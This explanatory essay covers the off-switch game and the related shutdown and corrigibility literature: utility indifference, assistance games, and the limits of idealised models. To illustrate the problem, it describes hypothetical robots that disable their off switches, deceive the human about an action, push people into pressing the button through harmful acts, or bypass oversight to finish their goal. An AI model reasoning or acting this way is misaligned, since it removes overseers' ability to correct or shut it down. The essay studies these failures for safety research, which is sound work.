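# The off-switch game: a two-player model of a human deciding whether to shut down a robot

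## Why switching off a machine might be hard

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model from game theory, the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what more than one party does. In the model, a human, H, can press a robot's off switch, and the robot, R, can disable the switch before she does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the model to work out when a robot that pursues its goal competently would leave the switch alone.

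The difficulty in switching off a machine appears only when we describe the machine as an agent, which in decision theory means anything that chooses between actions to reach a goal. Most people won't see much of a problem, because machines have switches and people use them.

### Goals as numbers

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent often cannot be sure which outcome an action will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This sum is the action's expected utility. A rational agent, in the technical sense, picks the action with the highest expected utility.

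Suppose a robot's job is to fetch coffee. Delivering the coffee has a utility of 10, and failing to deliver it has a utility of 0. The robot estimates a 20 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. The expected utility of setting out is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Engineers usually write a machine's goal as a reward function, a rule that scores what happens at each step, and the machine looks for the actions with the highest expected total score. For most of what follows, a reward function serves the same purpose as a utility function. But H's utility function describes what she actually wants, while a reward function is somebody's attempt to write that down, which can be wrong.

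A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with, before it observes any relevant evidence. The robot's 20 per cent is part of its prior. A prior can also cover the person's goal. For example, the robot might start with a 70 per cent probability that she wants coffee and a 30 per cent probability that she would rather have tea. The off-switch game relies on a prior about the person's goal.

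### From Turing to the coffee

In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) considered where people would stand if machines came to think better than they do. He supposed that people might keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but added that the species should still feel greatly humbled, in a passage that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote. He mentioned the switch only as an illustration and did not discuss whether it would work. Another part of the talk, which Jones (2004) quotes in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, bears more directly on the problem. Turing granted that a machine can do only what people order it to do, but said there is no need to suppose that people know what the consequences of their orders will be.

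If an order to a machine turns out badly, the obvious remedy is to cut the power. In *The Off Switch*, a set of slides for a talk on the game, Hadfield-Menell has a fictional sceptic called Sarah argue that there is no need to worry about advanced AI because people can always turn off a system that becomes a problem. This argument is often supported by the claim that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs a wish for self-preservation into it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace that claim to a 2015 Tech Insider article on the views of Facebook's artificial intelligence expert.

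The standard answer predates the article. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot, unless its designers take special precautions, "will resist being turned off". Its goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, so staying on serves that goal even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic but that very smart people continued to dispute it vociferously.

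Survival here is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, remarked in 2016 that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose the coffee robot can also disable its off switch before it leaves. This takes a minute, so the coffee arrives a little cooler and the outcome drops from 10 to 9. But nobody can then stop the robot, so it gets the 9 for certain, which is more than the 8 it expects if it leaves the switch working. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though its utility function mentions only coffee.

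In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) give resources and the preservation of an agent's present goals much the same status as survival. They allow for exceptions, especially where other agents respond to an agent's goals. For instance, an agent might benefit from changing its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it.

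Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) raises a more basic objection. It holds that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers defined, the space of chess moves. More computing power will help the program search that space better, but won't make it look for moves outside it, such as guarding a power cable. This seems right about chess programs, and it shows that Omohundro's argument assumes the machine can reason about its switch and act on it. Those who worry about shutdown accept this condition. They say the problem arises only for an agent with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options like disabling its shutdown code or talking its programmers out of pressing the button. So the disagreement is mostly about which machines meet the condition, and the objection has little force against a robot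 that does.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its first careful formal treatment in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent must meet at least four requirements. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

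An ordinary maximiser of expected utility falls short of this, and telling it about the mistake does not help. Suppose the programmers meant to give a robot the goal of fetching tea but accidentally gave it the goal of fetching coffee. A clever enough robot may work out what happened, but it still ranks its options by the goal it has. Fetching tea ranks poorly by that goal, so the robot has a reason to stop the programmers from correcting it.

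Soares and colleagues think that simply adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button would not work. The agent would still gain by influencing its programmers, so it would look for ways to do so that the written definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to the mistake of repairing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

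They then narrow the question to a shutdown button, as a simple case of correction in general. An agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or leave it, and the agent acts once more. The programmers have a normal utility function, U_N, which may contain errors, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards shutting down properly. The shutdown problem is to combine the two so that the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, has no incentive to cause or prevent a press, and builds only successors and subsystems that also obey shutdown commands. The agent should otherwise pursue U_N.

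The obvious way to combine U_N and U_S is to apply U_N if nobody presses the switch and U_S if somebody does. The robot's behavior then depends on how the two scales compare. If shutdown is worth 0 to the coffee robot, it disables the switch, as before. If shutdown is worth 15, the robot gets more utility from being off than on, so it has a reason to get somebody to press the switch. The second mistake could be more dangerous, since doing something harmful is a reliable way to make people press it.

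### What indifference achieves

The remedy that Soares and colleagues examine is to make the agent exactly indifferent to the button. The idea goes back to Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, whose technical report *Utility indifference*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem. In the version of 2015 the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a correction f, which depends on the agent's first action x:

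f(x) = E[U_N | no press, x] − E[U_S | press, x]

E stands for expected value. The first term is a bonus equal to the value the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the switch. The second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. Together they make a press and no press worth the same to the agent, whatever it has done beforehand.

For the coffee robot, the correction is 10. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10, compared with 9 if it disables the switch, so it leaves the switch alone. When somebody presses the button, the robot shuts down, because the correction is by then fixed and its actions can affect only U_S. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any U_N, however little, to change the probability of a press.

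The same theorem also reveals a weakness in the scheme, which is that the robot has no reason to keep its switch working. If the coffee robot's switch comes loose, the robot still expects 10, so it will not spend even a second repairing the switch or telling anyone. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a construction project and could make the machines halt when somebody presses the button. If doing so is at all inconvenient, the agent will not bother, however low the utility U_S assigns to machinery that keeps running. They add that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still leads an agent to act as if it held false beliefs, and so to take bad gambles.

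A coin toss shows a stranger defect. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore builds the arm. In effect, it reasons as though the button will never be pressed, and arranges for a press whenever the news is bad. This is harmless with a coin, but Soares and colleagues point out that an agent without access to its own button might commit itself to destructive acts after any disappointment, so that people would press it.

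### Why the authors of the game wanted more

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their model as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem, and they trace the difficulty to how earlier work treats the person at the button. That work assumes the person presses it with some probability, regardless of whether the robot was about to do something good or bad. Leaving the switch alone is then worth a weighted average of what running is worth and what being off is worth. Because an average never exceeds the larger of its two parts, the robot does at least as well by securing whichever outcome it prefers. A designer can at best make leaving the switch alone equally good.

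A robot that is indifferent between staying on and being switched off has no reason to preserve its off switch, as Hadfield-Menell points out in his slides, and a small disadvantage to either option is enough to end its indifference. He also suggests why fixed rewards lead to this problem. A designer builds an off switch because she does not yet know whether she will want to use it, but with a reward function defined over states of the world, she has to commit in advance to a preference between the robot being on and being off. He concludes that almost any choice she makes will result in a robot that is either useless or dangerous.

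"The Off-Switch Game" aims for a robot that does better, by its own standard, when its off switch works. Two changes make this possible. The robot's goal is to maximize H's utility, whatever that turns out to be, and the robot does not assume that it knows how to measure that utility. If H presses the switch, H has presumably seen something wrong, and a robot that works for H can use that information.

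Soares and colleagues had already considered making a system uncertain about its utility function, and doubted that this would be enough. In their example, the makers tell a system to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and leave it to learn what satisfies them. They expect that if anything goes wrong, they can voice their dissatisfaction. The system sets about learning whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain about what satisfies humans, but the makers' mistake is in the rule by which it learns, and nothing it observes will lead it to revise that rule.

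Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, all at the University of California at Berkeley, released the first version of their paper in November 2016. It appeared in the main track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) the following year (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). Until then, both sides of the argument over the off switch had relied largely on informal reasoning. The four researchers wanted a decision problem precise enough to solve, with assumptions they could vary one at a time. They built a game to find out whether a robot, R, that serves a human, H, without knowing exactly what she wants has anything to gain by letting her switch it off. R can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let H decide.

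## The players, the moves and the payoffs

The game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and one candidate action, a. Suppose R is tidying H's study and finds a box of old papers, and a is throwing the box away. If H has no more use for the papers, she gains some space, but if she still wants them, she loses something she cares about. H knows whether she still wants the papers, but R does not.

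### The order of play

The game runs as follows:

1. Chance fixes U_a, the utility to H of the action compared with the robot being off.
2. H learns U_a. R does not.
3. R makes one of three moves. It can carry out the action without giving H the chance to stop it (a), propose the action and wait for her answer (w(a)), or switch itself off (s).
4. If R chose w(a), H either allows the action, which R then carries out as promised, or presses the off switch. If R chose a or s, H has no move.

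Suppose that, in the study, U_a is 10 if H has finished with the papers and −6 if she wants them. R's belief assigns a probability of 1/2 to each case.

The opening move by chance represents R's uncertainty about H's wishes, which are not actually random. This is a standard device, called the Harsanyi transformation, for games in which one player does not know the other's payoffs. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) use it in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. An extra player called Nature picks the value of U_a, with probabilities that both players know, and only H sees the pick. R cannot tell the branch with 10 from the branch with −6, so it has to make the same move on both. For example, it cannot plan to throw the box away only if H has finished with it. Game theorists say that the two branches lie in one information set.

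H can respond differently on each branch, so her plan is a policy that gives, for each value of U_a, the probability that she lets the action go ahead. R knows this policy, so it can work out how likely H is to allow the action before proposing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also initially assume that R's belief matches the probabilities with which chance picks U_a.

### The payoff table

Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on R's move and on the answer H gives, or would have given if R had asked.

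| R's move | H would allow the action | H would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| w(a) | U_a | 0 |
| a | U_a | U_a |
| s | 0 | 0 |

If R acts directly, the payoff is U_a in both columns, because H's answer comes too late to change anything. When H wants the papers, she loses 6 even though she would have pressed the switch. If R switches itself off, the payoff is 0 in both columns, and when the papers are clutter, H misses a gain of 10 that she would have allowed. Her answer changes the payoff only in the top row, where she gets U_a if she lets R go ahead and 0 if she stops it.

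Some of the payoffs are equal only by assumption. U_a is the same whether R acts directly or with H's permission, so asking takes none of her time or attention. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that this makes human feedback free. The payoff of 0 is also the same whether R or H turns the robot off. Disabling the switch doesn't reduce the payoff either, whereas the coffee robot lost a minute and some warmth by doing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention adding such a penalty as one way to make the model more complex. Without these losses, a and w(a) differ only in who makes the final decision, which is the difference the game is meant to isolate.

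### Why being off counts as zero

A utility scale has no natural zero, so we can put the zero wherever is convenient. Garber and colleagues write the game with two separate payoffs, one for the action going ahead and one for the robot being off. Suppose that on H's own scale the study has a utility of 20 with the box still in it. Throwing the box away would bring this to 30 if the box held clutter, and to 14 if it held papers she wanted. The expected utility of throwing it away is then 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 14 = 22, compared with 20 for being off. Subtracting 20 from every outcome gives the 10, −6 and 0 used above, and the comparison becomes 2 against 0. R's choice stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the two options, which is still 2.

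This also works when the value of being off varies with the circumstances. We subtract the value of being off in each case. Every option then loses the same amount on average, so their ranking stays the same.

U_a measures how much better or worse the action is for H than having R off, which has a payoff of 0. Being off can still cause harm, for example if R stops suddenly while carrying a pan of boiling water. So even a fairly bad action can have a positive U_a if stopping would be worse. A negative U_a means only that H would rather have R off, and the action need not be a disaster.

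### A robot that works for H

R's payoff is H's utility, but this does not mean that R has H's desires. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, gives the example of a person who wants coffee in the morning. A robot can learn this by watching her, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a robot that simply adopted the goals it saw in someone's morning routine would wash its own face and then try to drink coffee. A robot working on her behalf would make the coffee while she washed.

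Economists study a similar relationship in principal–agent models, where a company (the principal) sets wages so that an employee (the agent) will act in its interest. The employee's own wishes may conflict with the company's. R has no wishes of its own, so it acts against H's interests only if it lacks information or has a wrong idea of what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that H cannot correctly write down her utility function and give it to R. She can tell R something about what she wants, but R still starts the game with some uncertainty. The assumption seems reasonable because it is easy to write down the wrong goal. The earlier paper cites an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a vacuum robot receives a reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again.

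H can judge the action perfectly even if she can't describe her utility function. She may know at a glance that she wants this box without being able to write a rule that would sort every piece of paper in the house. In a game with a single action, she could just tell R the value of U_a. Restricting her to allowing the action or pressing the off switch makes more sense if the box is one of a great many cases R might meet, most of which H could not have listed in advance.

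Even a robot that knew H's utility function exactly could need an off switch, because H may know some fact about the world that R lacks, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote. Suppose R knows how much H values a clear floor and how much she would mind losing papers she needs, but this morning the tax office wrote to her asking for receipts that are in the box. R has her values right but, not knowing about the letter, would still do something she knows to be disastrous. R's uncertainty about U_a can therefore come from not knowing what H cares about or from not knowing the facts that decide how the action serves her, and the payoff table is the same in both cases.

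### What counts as disabling the switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the move a as an action that bypasses human oversight and acts directly on the world, and they mention disabling the off switch as one way to do this. R could also lock the study door or wait until H is out. The game treats these methods alike because in each of them the action goes ahead and H has no chance to stop it.

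*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats any decision not to defer as disabling the switch. Read literally, this would include a robot that does nothing. It seems better to keep s, the robot turning itself off, separate from disabling the switch, as the original game does, because a robot that turns itself off too readily is useless but still under human control.

Filan asked Hadfield-Menell why R should have any say in whether it can be switched off. Hadfield-Menell agreed that it is "a little bit weird" for the robot to choose this, but explained that the aim was to understand the robot's incentive to bypass oversight, so the robot must have an option without oversight. If R had no way round H, it would wait for her answer whatever its goal was, and we could learn nothing about its incentives from its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include s for completeness.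 With s included, the incentive to defer, Δ, is measured against the better of two alternatives.

### A person's press and a lightning strike

So far H has based her answer on U_a. To see how much this matters, suppose that nobody interferes while R waits for an answer, but lightning cuts its power half the time, whatever is in the box.

If R waits, there are four possible outcomes, each with a probability of one quarter:

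- The papers are clutter and R throws them away, for a payoff of 10.
- The papers are clutter and lightning stops R, for a payoff of 0.
- H wants the papers and R throws them away, for a payoff of −6.
- H wants the papers and lightning stops R, for a payoff of 0.

The average is (10 + 0 − 6 + 0) / 4 = 1. If R acts at once, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2, so R does better if it protects its power supply and throws the box away.

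The same holds for any numbers, because waiting is worth a weighted average, as it was with a person who presses the button regardless of what the robot is about to do. If p is the probability, independent of U_a, that the action goes ahead after R waits, then

E[w(a)] = p × E[U_a] + (1 − p) × 0 = p × E[U_a].

Rather than wait, R does better to act if E[U_a] is positive and to switch off if it is negative. For instance, if the two possible values were 6 and −10, acting would be worth −2, waiting through the storm −1 and switching off 0. Waiting ties with the better option only if E[U_a] is 0, if lightning never stops an action that R expects to be good, or if it always stops one that R expects to be bad.

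If H controls the switch instead of lightning, she presses it when she wants the papers and lets R go ahead when she doesn't. She stops R half the time, as often as the lightning did, but waiting is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, compared with 2 for acting and 0 for switching off. Waiting is worth more with H at the switch because she stops only the bad actions, while lightning stops good and bad ones equally often.

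R can also learn more from H pressing the switch than from a lightning strike. After a strike, R still thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that H wanted the papers, but if H presses the switch, R can be certain that she wanted them. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that this correlation between R being turned off and the action being bad is the key to the incentive for oversight.

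This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues insist on modelling H as a player and not as an ordinary part of the environment, like the lightning. Strictly speaking, though, R only needs an interruption that depends on U_a. A device that could reliably detect which papers H wanted, and cut the power when R was about to throw them away, would serve R just as well. We have no such device for human wishes in general. H has the information and the same stake in the outcome as R, so it makes sense for her to control the switch.

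A person at a real switch will fall somewhere between the lightning and the faultless H of this example, so the original paper describes H's policy with probabilities. Wängberg and colleagues object that an H who makes mistakes is not strictly a player, because game theory assumes that players are rational. In their version, Nature also decides whether H pursues her utility or its exact opposite. They then treat the game as non-cooperative, since R and H can have opposing goals. The two versions differ mostly in how they describe the game. In both, R has the same payoffs and must judge how reliably H's answer tracks U_a.

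### A very small assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based the off-switch game on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a general framework they had published earlier in 2016. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, on the assumption that they are simply doing the task. CIRL turns this into a game in which a human and a robot both act and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Such games are now usually called assistance games.

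A CIRL game has a fixed list of components, and most of them are very simple in the off-switch game. Garber and colleagues map their own version of the game onto these components in a similar way.

| Ingredient of a CIRL game | In the off-switch game |
|---|---|
| States of the world | A single situation, in which R has an action in mind |
| Actions for H and R | H allows or presses; R chooses a, w(a) or s |
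| A rule for how actions change the state | Not needed, because the game ends after one round |
| A reward parameter that only H observes | U_a |
| A reward function that both players share | The payoff table |
| A prior over states and reward parameters | The probabilities with which chance picks U_a |
| A discount factor for later rewards | Not needed |

In the earlier paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a CIRL game has an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about the reward parameter. In the off-switch game, R decides in only one state, so its best move depends only on H's policy and R's belief about U_a.

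The larger games allow for teaching, which the off-switch game leaves out. In one example from the CIRL paper, H first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and R then works alone and makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.48 to H and a staple 0.52. If she thinks only of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.04. R concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but R infers that she values the two kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on R's. Her best action depends on what R will learn from it, and a model that treats her as part of the environment would miss this. Fern and colleagues had proposed a similar model of assistance in 2014 that did treat the human that way.

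In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a recent version of the general framework, the robot (R) sees what the human (H) does before it chooses its own action. The off-switch game reverses this order. R must commit to an action first, and H's answer ends the game. R has no later decision in which to use what it learns from her, and she has no reason to answer dishonestly.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses "assistance games" and "CIRL" as two names for one framework, while Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he regards CIRL as the simplest case of a broader class that includes the off-switch game. The off-switch game has one unknown number, three moves for R and a single yes-or-no choice for H, so it can be solved by hand. By comparison, *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier work as limited to small problems with around ten or fewer possible reward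 parameters, and presents an environment with about 10^400 of them.

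## What the game stands in for and what it leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the game small on purpose. They compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, probably the best-known model in game theory, and describe both as abstract models of a wide range of more complicated situations. Those situations might involve many humans and many machines that interact over a long time and communicate with, deceive or physically coerce one another. The researchers suggest that, at the extreme, H could be the human race and R could be all AI systems combined.

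R's three moves already cover some of these complications. Physical coercion counts as the move a, like any other way of bypassing H. Deception is harder to classify. Suppose R tells H that the box in her study contains only old newspapers. She still gives an answer, but it no longer depends on whether she wants what is in the box, so the lie has much the same effect as acting without her. This problem doesn't arise in the game because w(a) always involves an honest proposal.

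### Comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each spends one year in prison. If both confess, each spends six. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets ten years. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by confessing, because it means no years instead of one if the other stays silent, and six instead of ten if the other confesses. So both confess and serve six years, although both would have preferred that neither confess.

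The suspects know all the possible sentences, and telling one what the other will do would change nothing. The problem is that each cares only about their own sentence. If they cared equally about both, each would want the lowest total, and silence would always be better, because the total would be 2 years instead of 10 if the other stayed silent, and 10 instead of 12 if the other confessed.

In the off-switch game, H and R share the same payoffs from the start, but only H knows U_a. If R knew it too, R would throw away the clutter and keep the papers H wants, so it wouldn't matter whether the switch worked. Giving R this information would solve the game, but more information would not help the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma.

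Wängberg and colleagues bring back some of the conflict by treating a mistaken H as a player with the opposite goal to R's. Whenever she errs, their game is zero-sum, meaning the two payoffs add up to zero. But this is only a way to represent mistakes, and R is still trying to serve the real H.

The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma also suggests how to tell whether the off-switch game applies to a real situation. The Prisoner's Dilemma fits two countries deciding whether to buy more weapons if their payoffs are in the same order as the suspects', even though the countries don't face prison sentences. Similarly, the off-switch game fits a situation if R can bypass H, R's goal is to serve her, R is unsure whether a proposed action would serve her, and her answer depends on whether it would.

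### Three cases

Wängberg and colleagues emphasise that the game models any situation in which an agent can defer a decision to a human. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also presents it as a model of oversight in general. In his example, a coffee-making robot could cut costs by buying beans on the black market. It can show H the planned purchase and let her prevent it, buy the beans immediately without telling her, or turn itself off. H can prevent the purchase without switching the robot off, so the "off switch" can be any kind of veto.

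The table applies this reading to three cases of very different sizes.

| In the game | A payment assistant | A power grid controller | Humanity and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | The account holder | The operator on duty | The human race |
| R | Software that handles her bills | Software that keeps the grid stable | All AI systems together |
| a | Pays an invoice without asking | Cuts power to a district without asking | Make a far-reaching change that people cannot stop |
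| w(a) | Shows her the invoice and waits | Recommends the cut and waits | Propose the change and wait for a decision |
| s | Leaves the invoice unpaid | Hands over to manual control | Shut themselves down |

The payment assistant fits the game best. Suppose a builder's invoice arrives and the assistant cannot tell whether it is genuine. U_a is positive if the account holder owes the money and negative if she doesn't, and she knows whether the builder did the work. Unlike the robot in the game, the assistant stays on after she refuses a payment and moves on to the next bill. This doesn't matter much, as long as refusing leaves her in the same position as if the assistant had ignored the invoice.

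A bigger problem is that, after approving fifty genuine invoices, she may approve the next one without reading it. If she approves everything, her answer doesn't depend on U_a, and waiting is worth as much to the assistant as paying at once. The game also assumes that the assistant works for her. If its maker earns a commission on each payment and has designed it to maximise those commissions, she and the assistant no longer share a payoff. And if her bank requires a code that only she has, the assistant can't pay without her, so we can't infer its incentives from its good behaviour.

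With the power grid, the main difficulty is time. Suppose the controller detects that a line is overloaded and could stop the failure from spreading by cutting power to one district. The operator might need a minute to understand the situation, and by then the cut could be useless. But the game assigns the action the same value whether R acts at once or waits for permission. Wängberg and colleagues mention stock trading in milliseconds as another case in which people cannot process the data fast enough. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a self-driving car should not wait for its passenger either, because a person who has to turn their attention back to the road will do worse than the car's best guess. The game fits a grid controller's slower decisions better, such as which lines to take out of service for repairs next week.

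Handing a grid over to manual control during an emergency could do a lot of damage, and counting that outcome as 0 makes the damage easy to overlook. In his slides, Hadfield-Menell divides the challenges of designing an off switch into "ordinary" and "extraordinary" ones. The ordinary challenges are the expense of turning an agent off and the difficulty of telling whether a shutdown is necessary, which engineers also face with other machines. The extraordinary challenge is that the agent may act to prevent or subvert the shutdown. The game is mainly about this last challenge, but a grid operator would have to deal with all three.

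The game fits worst when H stands for humanity and R for all AI systems. H has a single utility function, but people disagree, and a change that is good for some will be bad for others. R makes a single move, but different companies and governments run different AI systems. If most of these systems ask for permission and one acts without it, their combined behavior doesn't match any of R's three moves. There may also be no clear moment to press a switch. A large change usually comes in small steps, and people may approve each one while becoming more dependent on the systems, so that turning everything off would do more harm.

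Hadfield-Menell accepts much of this. He told Filan that "we are the humans in this assistance game", but that the real version involves many people, rewards that change over time and a great deal of missing information. At that scale, the game seems more useful as an analogy. It can suggest that AI developers should care whether their systems have any reason to accept a veto, but it does not model how humanity would agree on when to use one.

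### The simplifications and the reasons for them

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain most of their omissions by saying they wanted the simplest model that would still produce qualitative results they could expect to generalise. Besides a penalty for disabling the switch, they suggest adding more options for R, H's uncertainty about R's plans, or a second human. They leave open how these changes would affect R's incentive to defer.

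Some of the simplifications only remove detail. For example, disabling the switch takes R no time or effort, which makes bypassing H as attractive as possible. If R leaves the switch alone in this case, it will also do so when disabling the switch is harder. Limiting R to one action is also harmless if H judges perfectly. A robot with ten possible actions can propose the one it expects to be best, and H will still stop it if that action is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that extra options make it harder to build a robot that is both useful and willing to defer, but this concerns how much of one quality the designer gives up to get the other.

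The game has only one human. This simplification doesn't matter if a second person would have the same utility function and knowledge as H, because either could hold the switch. But if the two would value the action differently, there is no single value of U_a for R to estimate.

The game assumes that R can disable its off switch, and that H can approve R's action, without any time or effort. The first assumption favours bypassing H, but the result depends much more heavily on the second, which makes deferring to her look better than it often is. If asking took up enough of H's time, R would serve her better by deciding alone.

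Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a single round because they were looking for general trends, in particular how R's uncertainty relates to its incentive to defer. Over several rounds, R would learn from H's answers and have less and less reason to ask. *The Oversight Game* (2025) gives an idea of how much a single round leaves out. In its many-step model, an AI system can act autonomously or ask for oversight. The model reduces to the off-switch game when the human always exercises oversight if asked, can only let the proposed action through or turn the system off, and no further rewards follow her decision. Under these conditions, she cannot suggest a better action.

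Even under these conditions, the two models share only the structure of the choice. In *The Oversight Game*, the incentive to permit oversight comes from rewards the system has learned, whereas in the off-switch game it comes from R's uncertainty about what H wants. Two systems could therefore face the same choice and both defer for different reasons, and a change that removed one system's incentive might not remove the other's.

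Hadfield-Menell and colleagues justify the assumption that H knows U_a by saying that H usually has some opportunity to observe R and get an idea of what it may do, so she can make "a somewhat informed choice". The game assumes perfect knowledge, which is much stronger. Garber and colleagues object that AI systems might have vast amounts of private information in many of the settings where shutdown is the greatest concern. When they drop the assumption, R sometimes avoids shutdown even though H is perfectly rational.

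The game also gives R no source of information about U_a except H's decision about the switch, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. If R could learn about U_a in another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and only then decide whether to act. In the study, R could lock the door, read through the papers and decide for itself about the box. The game doesn't allow this, so it can't show that R would refrain from it.

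### What an idealised model can show

Philosophers of science call this kind of deliberate simplification an idealisation. The standard example is Galileo ignoring friction and air resistance when he studied motion. This works for a heavy ball rolling down a smooth slope, because the little friction there is barely changes the answer, and a physicist can add it back later. Air resistance largely determines how a feather falls, so ignoring it there works badly.

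Whether the model can safely ignore the cost of asking for approval depends on how sure R is. If the papers in the study are equally likely to be clutter or not, waiting is worth 5 and acting 2, so a small cost of asking would not change R's choice. But if R were 99 per cent sure that the papers were clutter, waiting would be worth 9.90 and acting 9.84, and even a cost of 0.1 would stop R from asking.

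Social scientists build many models only to show that something is possible. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a board and moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The coins ended up in separate blocks, even when the rules let a coin stay where most of its neighbours were of the other kind. This shows that segregation can arise among people who would accept living in a minority, but showing that any actual city became segregated in this way would require evidence about the people who lived there.

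The off-switch game offers a counterexample to the claim that every capable machine with a goal will resist being switched off. R maximises expected utility, just as the coffee robot does, but it leaves its switch alone. To refute the claim, the example has to be consistent but not realistic. Omohundro allowed for such cases by making an exception for machines whose designers take special precautions. The game describes one precaution that works under stated conditions, so people who doubt the conclusion can say which condition they reject.

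But the game does not show whether any real system meets those conditions. It assumes that R's goal is to maximise H's utility, so it provides no evidence that engineers know how to build such a robot. It also does not show whether the account holder reads her invoices. The figures of 5 and 2 follow from payoffs chosen for the example, so they are not predictions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that they "believe" their core insights generalise beyond the simplification, and this hedge is appropriate because their proofs apply only to the game.

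One way to test that belief is to change the simplifications and see whether the result still holds. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the human first communicates her preferences, and the robot uses a machine learning model to estimate her utilities from them before it chooses a move. The robot still never disables its switch if the human is fully rational. This suggests that the result does not depend on exactly how H and R communicate. What H knows does seem to matter, because the result fails in the version by Garber and colleagues.

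### Hadfield-Menell's later account

Speaking to Filan in 2021, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as "first and foremost" an analytical tool for stating assumptions about a person and a machine and studying what follows. He did not think that building the AI systems of the time as solutions to such games would meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own. A system advanced enough to be a threat would have to track its uncertainty about people's goals, which he considered beyond the inference methods then available. He thought the models could point to research worth funding, especially on how to estimate uncertainty about utilities.

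Filan also asked how realistic it is to assume, as CIRL does, that the human knows her own reward function from the start. Hadfield-Menell replied that "like all models, it's wrong but perhaps useful", and added that he and others had since studied people who discover what they like by trying things. He thought designers could use the one-round game to see, very abstractly, what to pay attention to, and that it was simple enough to explain to friends with no technical background. But questions about how a system's behaviour changes over time need a model with more rounds.

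Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors also wanted to win an argument. Russell was giving talks about existential risk to AI researchers and kept hearing that people could just turn a dangerous system off. The four of them thought the point about incentives was relatively clear, and wrote the paper partly to set it out mathematically. When Filan asked whether this had worked, Hadfield-Menell said "not really", mainly because the people they were arguing with had moved on to other concerns. But he thought the paper and others like it had arguably helped make the subject less taboo.

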